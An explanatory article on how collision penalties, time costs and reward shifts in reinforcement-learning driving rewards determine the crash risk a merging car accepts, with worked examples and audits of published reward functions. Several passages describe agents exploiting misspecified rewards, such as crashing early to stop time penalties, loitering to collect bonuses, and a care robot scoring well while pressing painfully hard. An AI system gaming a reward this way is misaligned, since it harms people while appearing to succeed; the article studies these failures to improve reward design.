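# Combining task rewards with safety penalties in reinforcement learning, and how the size of the penalty shapes behaviour

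## A reward function for merging onto a highway

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Programs trained this way play backgammon and Go, control robots and, mostly in simulators, drive cars. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that turns what happens at each moment into a number, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that makes the total large.

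Most practical tasks involve several aims. A car should reach its destination without wasting time or hitting anyone. Since the agent maximises one number, the designer has to assign a number to each aim and add them together: a reward for finishing, a penalty for time taken and a penalty for harm. Their relative sizes determine how much danger the best behaviour involves, and whether the car waits or goes.

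### The car on the ramp

Merging onto a highway brings safety into conflict with efficiency. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a ramp lane that ends at an obstruction, so the car must move into the main lane before it gets there, among human drivers who differ in speed and intention. Driving slowly and waiting for a large gap is safer, but it takes longer and reduces the number of vehicles the ramp can carry.

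The state is the information on which the agent bases its decision. *A Review on Reinforcement Learning-based Highway Autonomous Vehicle Control* finds that most designs include the position and speed of the car and of its neighbours, from just the vehicles directly ahead and behind to as many as eight vehicles. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. Some studies let the agent set the acceleration directly, while others give it a few options, such as speeding up, slowing down, holding speed or changing lane. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts this rule.

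At each time step, the agent acts, the traffic moves, and the reward function outputs a number, the reward. The traffic's movement is partly random, since one driver may make room and another may not. The standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, represents this randomness by assigning a probability to each possible next state, given the current state and the action. An episode is one attempt at the task, starting on the ramp and ending when the car merges, crashes or runs out of time. The return is the sum of the rewards over that episode.

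Many learning algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step of delay. The return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 counts for about 9.0 after a delay of ten steps and about 8.2 after twenty. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use the plain sum to compare published driving rewards because they consider it generally the correct objective for episodic tasks, although nearly all the papers they examined use discounting to help learning.

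The same policy will produce different returns depending on the traffic. The agent therefore maximises the expected return, which is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Under a given reward function, one policy is better than another if its expected return is higher. The absolute level has no meaning, so a policy with an expected return of −3 is the best available if every alternative has a lower one.

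It follows that the unit of reward is arbitrary. If the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, every return and every expected return grows or shrinks by that factor, and the order of the policies stays as it was. Only the ratios between the terms can change which policy is best. (The unit can still affect how smoothly an algorithm learns, which is a separate matter.)

### The example in numbers

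From here on, the example uses one-second steps and no discounting. The car receives a task reward G = 10 once, for completing the merge, and a time penalty c = 0.1 for every second until the episode ends. A crash ends the episode and subtracts a collision penalty K, whose value is left unspecified. The episode also ends if it reaches 100 seconds, with no additional penalty.

Because each term is a simple amount, the expected return of any policy reduces to three quantities, the probability of merging, the average duration of an episode in seconds and the probability of a crash:

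expected return = 10 × P(merge) − 0.1 × (average duration) − K × P(crash)

One cautious policy always merges safely, after 10 seconds in half of all episodes and after 20 seconds in the other half. Its expected return is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Four example episodes have the following returns.

| Episode | Calculation | Return with K = 5 | Return with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick merge after 10 s | 10 − 1 | 9 | 9 |
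| Patient merge after 20 s | 10 − 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Waiting out the 100 s limit | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Crash at 5 s | −0.5 − K | −5.5 | −20.5 |

With K = 5, a car that hits another vehicle after five seconds scores −5.5, while a car that sits harmlessly on the ramp until time runs out scores −10, so crashing earns a higher score than waiting. Waiting scores higher than this crash only when K is above 9.5. With K = 20, for example, the crash scores −20.5. A designer could easily overlook the problem, because a penalty of 5 looks large enough to deter crashes when one compares the crash only with a successful merge, which scores 13.5 or 14.5 points more. The problem arises because the time cost reaches 10 points by the end of a full wait.

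With either value of K, both merges score well above a crash, so the agent gains nothing by crashing on purpose when a safe gap soon opens. The order of the two bad outcomes matters when no safe gap appears and the agent must either force its way in or stay put. It can also matter during training, before the agent has learned to merge.

A quick merge earns one point more than a patient one, a smaller difference in the table that matters just as much. The car gains that point by taking an earlier, perhaps tighter, gap. How much crash risk the point can justify depends on K.

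Dividing everything by ten gives G = 1, c = 0.01 and a penalty of 0.5 or 2 instead of 5 or 20, and the rankings stay the same. We therefore can't tell how careful the best policy will be from the collision penalty alone, whether it is 1 or 200.

### What published ramp-merging studies reward

Published driving rewards usually have more terms than this, but the same structure. According to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021), researchers commonly write the reward as a linear combination of factors, with collisions the most frequent measure of safety and speed the most frequent measure of efficiency. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form as a weighted sum:

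r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

Each w is a weight, a fixed number that sets how much its term counts. The merging example is such a sum, without terms for comfort or traffic rules. If the safety term is −1 at a crash and 0 otherwise, its weight is K. *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same convention for collisions and adds weighted terms for speed, headway (the time gap to the vehicle ahead) and lane changes, as well as a weighted penalty for lingering on the ramp.

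Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed add reward terms without explicit weights, and they object that this gives safety the same weight as progress. But the size of a term also acts as a weight, so a crash term of −200 beside a success term of +1 is heavily weighted even without an explicit coefficient. Their stronger objection is that a hand-picked collision penalty is hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms.

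The basic safety term in ramp-merging studies is a one-off penalty for a crash. In *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the car receives +1 when it gets 100 metres past the merging point, −1 when it collides and −0.5 when it comes to a stop. The collision penalty is larger because collisions are more catastrophic. On the scale of the merging example, these values would be a task reward of 10, a K of 10 and a penalty of 5 for stopping. *Co-Optimization of On-Ramp Merging and Plug-In Hybrid Electric Vehicle Power Split* (2022) keeps the +1 and the −1 but also gives −1 for stopping. *Decision-Making under On-Ramp merge Scenarios by Distributional Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) gives −200 for either a collision or running out of time. In these last two designs, the final reward is the same for a collision as for stopping or running out of time, so only the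 terms that accumulate along the way can rank the harmless failure above the harmful one.

Many designs also penalise danger short of a crash. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises a car whose time-to-collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, falls to 1.2 seconds or less. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging under Stochastic Communication Latency* (2024) applies a penalty that rises and then levels off as the gap to a neighbouring vehicle shrinks.

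That study comes closest to the merging example, since it combines one-off rewards for merging, for reaching the goal and for safety violations with a fixed "existence penalty" at every step, which corresponds to c. Other studies encourage efficiency differently. *Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a penalty for merging time and another term for the congestion that the merge causes. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging* has no time penalty, because its discount factor of 0.99 already makes an early success worth more than a late one. *Z-Merge* penalises a car more as it nears the end of the acceleration lane without having merged, which discourages it from getting stuck there.

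Comfort terms mostly penalise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. An early ramp study, *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space* (2018), instead used the size of the acceleration, alongside terms for distance and promptness. Reward functions have since come to include more terms. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026), which trains several vehicles together, sums seven kinds of term. Four cover collisions, traffic flow, waiting and reaching the goal, and the other three cover the velocity, efficiency and comfort of individual vehicles.

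Of the sixteen ramp-merging studies that Tian and colleagues tabulate, fourteen address efficiency in some way and nine address safety, but only seven address both. The omission of safety is less concerning in some of the efficiency-only studies, because they control traffic flow, for example by metering how many vehicles enter from the ramp, and do not steer a single car through a gap. For highway driving more broadly, *A Review on Reinforcement Learning-based Highway Autonomous Vehicle Control* finds safety and efficiency terms in most papers and comfort terms in fewer. It also finds collision penalties ranging from minor deductions to −100 plus termination of the episode.

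Researchers mostly set the weights by hand. *Co-Optimization of On-Ramp Merging* reports giving top priority in tuning to safety and traffic flow, followed by passenger comfort and then energy. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed the rewards in their driving papers, and all eight teams that explained their process had written a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. Of the ten papers they examined most closely, only one fully specified its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and length of time step. Without these, a reader cannot compute a table of returns like the one above, and so cannot tell what a published penalty implies.

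### Ranking, learning and intention

A trained car may crash too often, or never leave the ramp, for different reasons. Finding the reason is easier if we distinguish between the behaviour the reward function ranks highest, the behaviour the learning algorithm finds, and the behaviour people wanted.

The ranking can be calculated from the rewards and the traffic's behaviour, without a training run. The table shows that K = 5 ranks a crash above a full wait. Knox and colleagues applied a similar check to nine published reward functions. They compared a drive that crashes halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked, and the crash had the higher return in seven of the nine.

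The algorithm can learn a policy much worse than the one the reward function ranks highest, because it learns only from the episodes it has tried. Early in training, a car may crash on nearly every attempt to merge. With K = 20, those attempts return about −20 each while waiting returns −10, so the algorithm estimates that waiting is better, although a safe merge would return 8. If it stops exploring at this point, it will produce a car that never merges.

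A reward function is only an attempt to write down what people want. Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Several of the terms above go against this advice. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, describes a style of driving that often goes with good results, but changing lanes is sometimes the safe thing to do. Such extra guidance is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues were confident that they had found it in 13 of the 19 driving papers they surveyed.

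Papers often report too little for a reader to tell these causes apart. Of eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only three reported the trained policies' return. The rest reported other measures, such as success or collision rates. If the cars in such a paper collide often, a reader cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or maximised a reward that penalised collisions too lightly. Better training would help in the first case, but in the second it would only make the car pursue the wrong ranking more effectively.

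## How the size of the penalty sets the crash risk an agent accepts

In the merging example, a quick merge earns one point more than a patient one. Suppose that when the car tries the quick merge, it misjudges the gap with probability p and crashes after five seconds, and otherwise merges after ten seconds as before. The patient merge takes 20 seconds and never crashes. Whether the extra point justifies the risk depends on p and the collision penalty K.

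### Calculating the indifference point

A successful quick merge returns 9 and a crash returns −0.5 − K, so the expected return of attempting the quick merge is

(1 − p) × 9 + p × (−0.5 − K) = 9 − p × (9.5 + K)

The patient merge returns 8. The quick merge is better if p × (9.5 + K) is less than 1, that is, if

p < 1 / (9.5 + K)

The two options tie at a value of p called the indifference point. The best policy takes the early gap when p is below this point and waits for the larger gap when p is above it. The numerator, 1, is what the car gains if the gamble succeeds. The denominator is the difference between success and a crash, and it is 9.5 even when K is zero because a car that crashes never collects the reward for merging.

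The same reasoning works for any choice between a risky option and a safe one:

indifference point = (return if the risk pays off − return of the safe option) / (return if the risk pays off − return after a crash)

If the only safe option is to sit on the ramp until the 100-second limit, which returns −10, the numerator becomes 9 + 10 = 19 and the limit on p is 19 / (9.5 + K).

| Collision penalty K | Highest crash risk worth taking to merge 10 s sooner | Highest crash risk worth taking to avoid a full wait |
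|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9% | any risk, even a certain crash |
| 20 | 3.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.91% | 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.099% | 1.88% |

When K is large, the 9.5 hardly matters, so a penalty ten times as large cuts the accepted risk to about a tenth. A small K has less effect. Even with no collision penalty, the best policy avoids a quick merge when the chance of a crash is above 10.5%, and a penalty of 5 lowers that threshold only to 6.9%.

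A designer who knows how much risk is acceptable can solve for the penalty instead. To rule out quick merges with a crash risk above 1 in 10,000, K has to be about 9,990, or roughly a thousand times the task reward.

In every row where both limits are below 100%, the second limit is 19 times the first. Changing K moves them together, so the designer can't use K alone to reduce the risk the car accepts to save ten seconds without also reducing the risk it accepts when the alternative is never merging. That would require changing the task reward, the time cost or the time limit.

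### When the best policy is to stay on the ramp

Now suppose the traffic is so dense that every possible merge has at least a 2% chance of a crash. The highest expected return from merging is 9 − 0.02 × (9.5 + K). With K = 100 this is 6.8, above the −10 for waiting, so the best policy merges. With K = 1,000 it is −11.2, so the best policy stays on the ramp until time runs out. The best policy switches from merging to waiting at K = 940.5.

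The second car has found the policy with the highest expected return for this reward function and traffic, though people who watch it will probably conclude that something went wrong in training. A better algorithm or longer training would produce the same behaviour. This kind of freezing differs from the failure described earlier, in which a car gives up on merging before it has learned to merge safely. Comparing the estimated crash risk of the best available merge with the indifference point shows which of the two has occurred.

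The frozen car isn't obviously the worse of the two. With K = 100, the car crashes in one merge out of fifty, a risk few people would accept to get off a ramp. Knox and colleagues point out that human drivers make a similar decision when they stay at home in severe weather. Reducing K to get the car to merge in this traffic makes sense only if a 2% crash risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the designer has to give the car a safer way to merge, such as an action that signals to other drivers and waits for one to make room, or accept that it will sometimes stay put.

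### The risk that published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues used this kind of calculation to audit real reward functions, first posting their results in April 2021. They collected 19 publications on learned driving, including every one they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from venues that specialise in driving. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and asked the researchers for missing details. They could estimate returns for nine. In the tenth, collisions were apparently impossible in the simulated task.

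Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. One of the seven, for a 2018 system called CIRL, subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle. It also adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second, so a car doing 60 km/h regains those 100 points in less than 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate that the drive ending in a crash returns 16,900 points and the parked car returns 0.

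The reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is more extreme. Each metre of progress earns one point, and the collision damage term subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck. Finishing the drive still scores about twice as much as crashing halfway, because the crash cuts off the remaining progress reward. A car that can finish safely therefore has an incentive to do so, but it comes almost entirely from the progress reward.

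One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads. The other six were meant for ordinary driving.

The other two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash and below the successful drive, so they have an indifference point. The first, from a 2018 study of crossing intersections, gives +1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, with a limit of 20 seconds. Multiplied by ten, these rewards nearly match the merging example with K = 100, since a full wait loses 10 points in both. A successful crossing returns 0.8, staying put returns −1 and a crash halfway returns −10.1. The indifference point is 1.8 / 10.9, or 16.5%, close to the 17.4% in the table above.

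The second belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving slowly through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. At the system's average speed of about 1.35 metres per second, roughly walking pace, the penalty is about 2,326. A successful drive returns −31.4 and staying put returns −120, which gives an indifference point of 3.8%. (The appendix to the audit prints the return of the crash as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the published result.)

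To make these percentages easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert them into distance. If a fraction p of trips end in a crash, the car completes (1 − p)/p trips for every crash, plus the first half of the trip on which it crashes:

kilometres per collision = ((1 − p)/p + 0.5) × length of one trip

(Their formula looks slightly different because p in it is the probability of success.) The intersection crossing is about 20 metres long, which gives 0.11 km per collision. LeTS-Drive's trips are about 40 metres long, which gives 1.02 km per collision.

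Knox and colleagues compare these figures with police-reported crashes among US drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre, and they multiply that group's risk by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of the same age. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, ranks driving above staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager. This implies that the estimate for the drunk teenager is around one crash every 2,000 km.

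All these numbers are rough. The returns are undiscounted, and Knox and colleagues had to guess several speeds and trip lengths, assuming a trip of 1 km where a paper gave too little information. For LeTS-Drive, they assumed that running out of time ended the episode, although it didn't in the original training. The human figures leave out minor bumps that nobody reported to the police, while a simulator may count every contact. Knox and colleagues encourage readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold. For the most cautious reward function, the assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the conclusion, which seems unlikely.

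These distances describe the worst driving that each reward function still scores above not driving at all. They don't predict how often a trained car will crash. Suppose the merge in the example covers 300 metres. With K = 100, the best policy would accept a crash every 1.6 km if the alternative were to wait the full 100 seconds, but only one every 33 km if it could make the patient merge instead. A car with a safe option may therefore crash far less often than the test suggests. The test is more useful for a car that hasn't learned to drive well, because it shows whether the reward function would score that car's driving below leaving it parked.

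Assuming 300 metres again, K would have to be about 127,000 before waiting ranked above merging at the drunk teenager's crash rate. Researchers have a practical reason to use smaller penalties, which can make learning easier, but easier learning doesn't change which behaviour scores highest under a small penalty.

The audited reward functions date from 2017 to 2020, and newer ones may be better. A 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues covers several of the same functions and some newer ones, but it doesn't calculate the crash risk an agent would accept under them. Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method for validating reward functions in the literature, the manual one of Knox and colleagues, and doubt that anyone can apply all of it by hand to a task as complex as driving. They suggest starting from programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic situations.

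*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a more general measure, which compares a person's preferences with those that a reward function implies. The preferences are between distributions over episodes, so a designer can ask people about a 2% chance of a crash as well as a certain one. The measure can mislead the designer if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe. This is a problem for crash risks, because most people have little practice choosing between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 100,000.

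### Choosing weights by trial and error

Researchers can easily choose a collision penalty under which parking scores better than driving, because the trial-and-error process that all eight teams described to Knox and colleagues doesn't require anyone to calculate an indifference point. The penalty looks large enough if the car rarely crashes in the simulator.

Researchers also design rewards by trial and error outside driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of the 24 reinforcement learning experts surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

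The car's behaviour depends on the traffic as well as on the weights. If a designer tunes the merging example in light traffic, where patient merges are safe, K = 1,000 works well because it stops the car from taking tight gaps and delays it by only ten seconds. In the dense traffic described above, the same penalty keeps the car on the ramp. A designer who instead tuned K in dense traffic, lowering it until the car merged, would get a car that takes needless risks when the road is clear. In both cases, the car would have behaved acceptably in the traffic used for tuning by the time the designer stopped.

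Weights can also work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of time steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They generated 5,196 such functions, trained agents with them, and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. When they changed the learning algorithm or its settings, such as the discount factor, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one.

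They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for this world. In 68% of cases the reward function was overfit, meaning it suited the expert's own choice of algorithm or settings and did worse with others. More seriously, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. The reward function for this world had only four numbers to set, and one for driving has many more.

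Booth and colleagues trace some of these mistakes to the way the experts tended to rate how good each situation was compared with the others, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole episode. The merging example with K = 5 contains the same mistake, since the penalty for a crash is fifty times the penalty for a second of waiting, but a full wait lasts a hundred seconds.

Knox and colleagues accept some trial and error. If watching a trained car shows the designer that the reward function leaves out something people care about, such as passengers' comfort, Knox and colleagues think the designer should add it. But they object to changing the task's definition so that a particular algorithm does better at it. They also suspect that designers usually train the final car for longer than the cars they watched while tuning, in which case the final car may behave in ways the designer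 never saw.

Language models can now do much of this work. Usually, a model writes several reward functions as code, a learning algorithm trains an agent with each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robot tasks. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight generated reward functions produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst produced one that never succeeded. Further rounds helped less and less, probably because most of the reward functions were weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights.

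An automated search is faster, but it still depends on the score that guides it. In the same study, a simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained robots. On the care tasks, their ratings of task completion agreed only weakly with the benchmark, though two raters is a small sample. Contact force is hard to see in a video. A near miss at a merge could be similarly hard to judge, and no single recording could show a crash risk of 1 in 1,000.

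Another option is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the weights from recordings of good drivers by looking for weights under which the recorded driving would score well. Abouelazm and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computing power and varied data, and that the right weights may differ from one manoeuvre to another. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check the result without already knowing the correct reward function. One can at least calculate the inferred reward function's indifference points, as for one written by hand.

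### Pricing every term in money

Designers are drawn to trial and error partly because the reward terms have different units, with no obvious exchange rate between seconds and collisions. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. The return of a drive would then be the change it causes in expected net profit, added up over everyone it affects, and the terms would need no further weights. Researchers already use currency rewards for tasks such as trading stocks and collecting taxes, but Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a car this way.

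Governments routinely put a price on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They use a figure called the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, then together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current US figure. Its latest version took effect in March 2026 and uses 2025 as its base year.

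The merging example also needs a value for travel time, which the department gives in its *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. Suppose, for illustration, that the time of the car's one occupant is worth $20 an hour and that one merging crash in 1,000 kills somebody. The conversion is then as follows.

- One second of waiting costs $20 / 3,600, or about 0.56 cents. The example charges 0.1 points for it, so one point is worth about 5.6 cents.
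- An average crash costs $14.2 million / 1,000 = $14,200 in lost life, without counting injuries or damage to the vehicles.
- In points, the collision penalty is $14,200 / $0.056, or about 256,000.

With this penalty, the quick merge is worth its risk only if it crashes less than once in about 256,000 attempts. The calculation can also be reversed to convert a penalty into dollars. At 5.6 cents a point, K = 100 equals $5.60 per crash and K = 1,000 equals $56, less than the cost of a scratched bumper. Nobody would defend those penalties after seeing them in dollars, which is perhaps the best argument for using money even when the figures are uncertain.

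Estimates of the monetary value of a life are uncertain. When the department set the value at $9.1 million in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, it told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Scaling that range to today's figure would put the indifference point of the quick merge between about 1 in 146,000 and 1 in 362,000. Agencies also disagree about method. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance it had issued less than two years earlier, citing weaknesses in the supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation. It went back to its previous method and still values lives in money.

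This uncertainty is small compared with the gap between 256,000 and the penalties in the table. The guess that one crash in 1,000 is fatal matters more. If one in 100 were fatal, the penalty would be ten times as large. The true rate will vary with speed, vehicle type and road.

Other parts of a drive are harder to price. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. If each kilometre of progress has a fixed price, the two services earn the same, but the researchers would much rather use the second. Breaking the law may lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious single price for all three. Braking late harms a passenger who is frightened by it, even if the car was never in danger. In the merging example, the conversion above puts a price on time and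 crashes but not on completing the merge. Keeping G = 10 would value the merge at 56 cents, which is hard to justify for a passenger on the way to hospital.

There is also a moral objection, which better data would not remove. The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves. In a merge, the passenger saves the ten seconds, but drivers in the main lane bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. If the designer adds up everyone's gains and losses, the merge counts as acceptable whenever the total is positive. A designer who thinks other road users are entitled to more protection could put a higher price on their injuries, but would have to make a moral judgement about how much their safety should count, because surveys of what people pay for their own safety can't supply that price.

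## Time costs, speed rewards and the end of the episode

A crash in the merging example subtracts the collision penalty K from the return, but it also ends the episode, so the car stops losing 0.1 points a second. This second effect is easy to miss because it has no term of its own in the reward function, but early in an episode it can outweigh the collision penalty. If the designer rewards the car for each second on the road instead of penalising it, ending the episode early lowers the return.

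### Crashing to save time

Suppose the car has waited t seconds and expects no gap before the 100-second limit. If it crashes now, the episode returns −0.1t − K. If it waits, the episode returns −10. Crashing is better when

K < 0.1 × (100 − t)

The right-hand side is the sum of the time charges still to come. With K = 5, the car gets a higher return by crashing than by waiting at any point in the first 50 seconds, and it does best to crash early because each second of delay subtracts another 0.1 from its return. A penalty of 10 or more removes the incentive to crash throughout the episode.

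Crashing on purpose can score higher even when a safe gap might still come. Suppose that at second 20 there is a probability q of a safe gap at second 40, and no chance of one at any other time. Crashing immediately loses 5 points. Waiting until second 40 loses 2 points in time penalties, after which the car either merges and collects 10 points or finds no gap and crashes for −5, which is a smaller loss than waiting out the last 60 seconds. The expected score from waiting is therefore 8q − 7(1 − q), or 15q − 7, which is better than −5 only if q is above 2/15, about 13%. With a 10% chance of a safe merge, for example, the car would score higher on average by crashing immediately.

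The designer can remove the incentive without changing K by giving a crashed car the time penalty for the seconds left in the episode. A crash then returns −10 − K whenever it happens, which is worse than a full wait. The change also makes the car more careful in ordinary traffic. With K = 5, the highest crash risk worth taking for a quick merge falls from 6.9% to 4.2%, because a crash after five seconds now lowers the return by another 9.5 points.

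### Paying the car to stay on the road

Now suppose the car receives 0.1 points per second instead of losing them. If it crashes at second t, it loses the 0.1 × (100 − t) points it could have earned by staying on the ramp. At second 5 this hidden penalty is 9.5 points, so the car has a reason to avoid crashing even if K is zero. By second 95 the penalty is only 0.5 points.

Completing the merge also ends the episode. With a task reward of 5, a car that merges after 20 seconds earns 2 + 5 = 7, while a car that waits on the ramp until the time limit earns 10. Merging at second t earns more than waiting only if the task reward is above 0.1 × (100 − t).

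With the original task reward of 10, merging at any point earns more than waiting out the whole episode, but the car still earns 0.1 for each second it delays. It earns 12 by merging after 20 seconds and 19.9 by merging after 99. As long as safe gaps keep coming, the best policy without discounting is to merge at the last moment, and a larger task reward doesn't change this.

Trained agents sometimes do loiter. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. When trained with a standard learning algorithm and no discounting, the robot actively stayed in place and collected the bonus. It could have earned more by hopping, so the algorithm had also failed to find the best policy.

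### Does shifting every reward change the best policy?

Many driving simulators reward speed. One of them is highway-env, a simple open-source simulator of highway traffic. Its documentation, in the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, gives the usual form of the reward at each step:

R = a × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b × collision

Here v is the car's speed, v_min and v_max are the ends of the speed range, a and b are weights, and the collision term is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise. By convention, the simulator then rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The Farama Foundation justifies this by saying that scaling and shifting rewards don't change the optimal policy. It also forbids negative rewards, because they may encourage the agent to cause a collision to end an episode early.

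These two statements are hard to reconcile. If adding a constant to every reward never changed the best policy, an agent with negative rewards would have no more reason to crash than one whose rewards had been shifted above zero.

The statement about scaling is correct. Shifting is different because adding a constant b to every reward adds b × (number of steps) to the return, so longer episodes gain more. The merging example shows this effect with K = 5 and the original task reward of 10.

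| Episode | Original: cost of 0.1 per second | 0.1 added: no time term | 0.2 added: bonus of 0.1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge after 10 s | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Merge after 20 s | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Merge after 99 s | 0.1 | 10 | 19.9 |
| Full wait | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Crash at 5 s | −5.5 | −5 | −4.5 |

Adding 0.1 is enough to make the crash score lower than the full wait, which is the purpose of the ban on negative rewards, but it also removes any reason to hurry. Adding 0.2 reverses the ranking of the merges, so the latest scores highest.

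Pardo and colleagues describe a convention that makes the reason clearer. It treats an episode that has ended as continuing forever in a state the agent never leaves, where every reward is 0. A shift raises all the rewards except these zeros, so it changes how attractive ending the episode is. If all episodes have the same length, or none ever ends, every policy gains the same amount and the shift doesn't affect which policy is best.

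Two of highway-env's tasks differ in whether the car's speed affects the length of the episode. The highway task, described on the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, lasts a fixed 40 seconds by default unless the car crashes. Shifting the reward by a constant adds the same amount to every drive that avoids a crash, so it only makes crashing relatively worse. The merge task ends when the car arrives, so its length depends on how fast the car drives.

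The learning car in that task is already on the highway and has to keep its speed up while making room for vehicles from the ramp. The Farama Foundation's *Merge* page lists the default weights as −1 for a collision, 0.2 for high speed, 0.1 for driving in the right-hand lane and −0.05 for a lane change. A further weight of −0.5 applies when vehicles in the merging lane travel below their target speed. The speed range is 20 to 30 metres per second, and the car acts once a second.

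The Farama Foundation's simulator code maps the weighted sum from the range −1.5 to 0.3 onto 0 to 1. The car starts at the 30-metre mark, and the episode has no time limit, ending only when the car crashes or passes the 370-metre mark.

A car that stays in the right-hand lane finishes in 12 steps at 30 metres per second and in about 17 steps at 20 metres per second. This example leaves out the term for slow merging vehicles.

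| Drive | Weighted sum per step | Total before mapping | Mapped reward per step | Total after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 12 steps | 0.3 | 3.6 | 1 | 12 |
| Slow, 17 steps | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.89 | 15.1 |

The mapping reverses the ranking. Before the mapping, the fast drive leads by 1.9 points, but the shift of 1.5 per step gives the slow drive an extra 7.5. Discounting at 0.99 doesn't restore the original order, which takes a discount factor below about 0.88. A designer who reads only the weights would wrongly conclude that this task rewards speed.

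The same mapping changes how much reward the car loses by crashing. If the fast car crashes on its fifth step, that step still earns 0.44 instead of 1. The collision weight accounts for this loss of 0.56, and the car loses another 7 points by missing the remaining seven steps. On the last step of the drive, a crash loses only the 0.56. The deterrent is therefore strongest at the start of the drive and weakest at the end, although the risk to other drivers is no smaller there.

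Whether cars trained in the simulator actually drive slowly also depends on the other traffic, the omitted penalty and the learning algorithm.

### Discounting a distant crash

The example has so far ignored discounting. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives after 100 steps counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its size. A delayed penalty of K = 20 is then equivalent to an immediate penalty of 7.3.

Discounting shrinks the success reward and the crash penalty by nearly the same factor if they would come at about the same time. It changes the trade-off more when the reward comes first. Suppose an action earns one point immediately but might cause a crash later, with a penalty of K = 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring whatever else the crash would forfeit, the action is worth taking at a crash risk of up to 5% if the crash would follow at once, and up to 13.7% if it would come 100 steps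 later.

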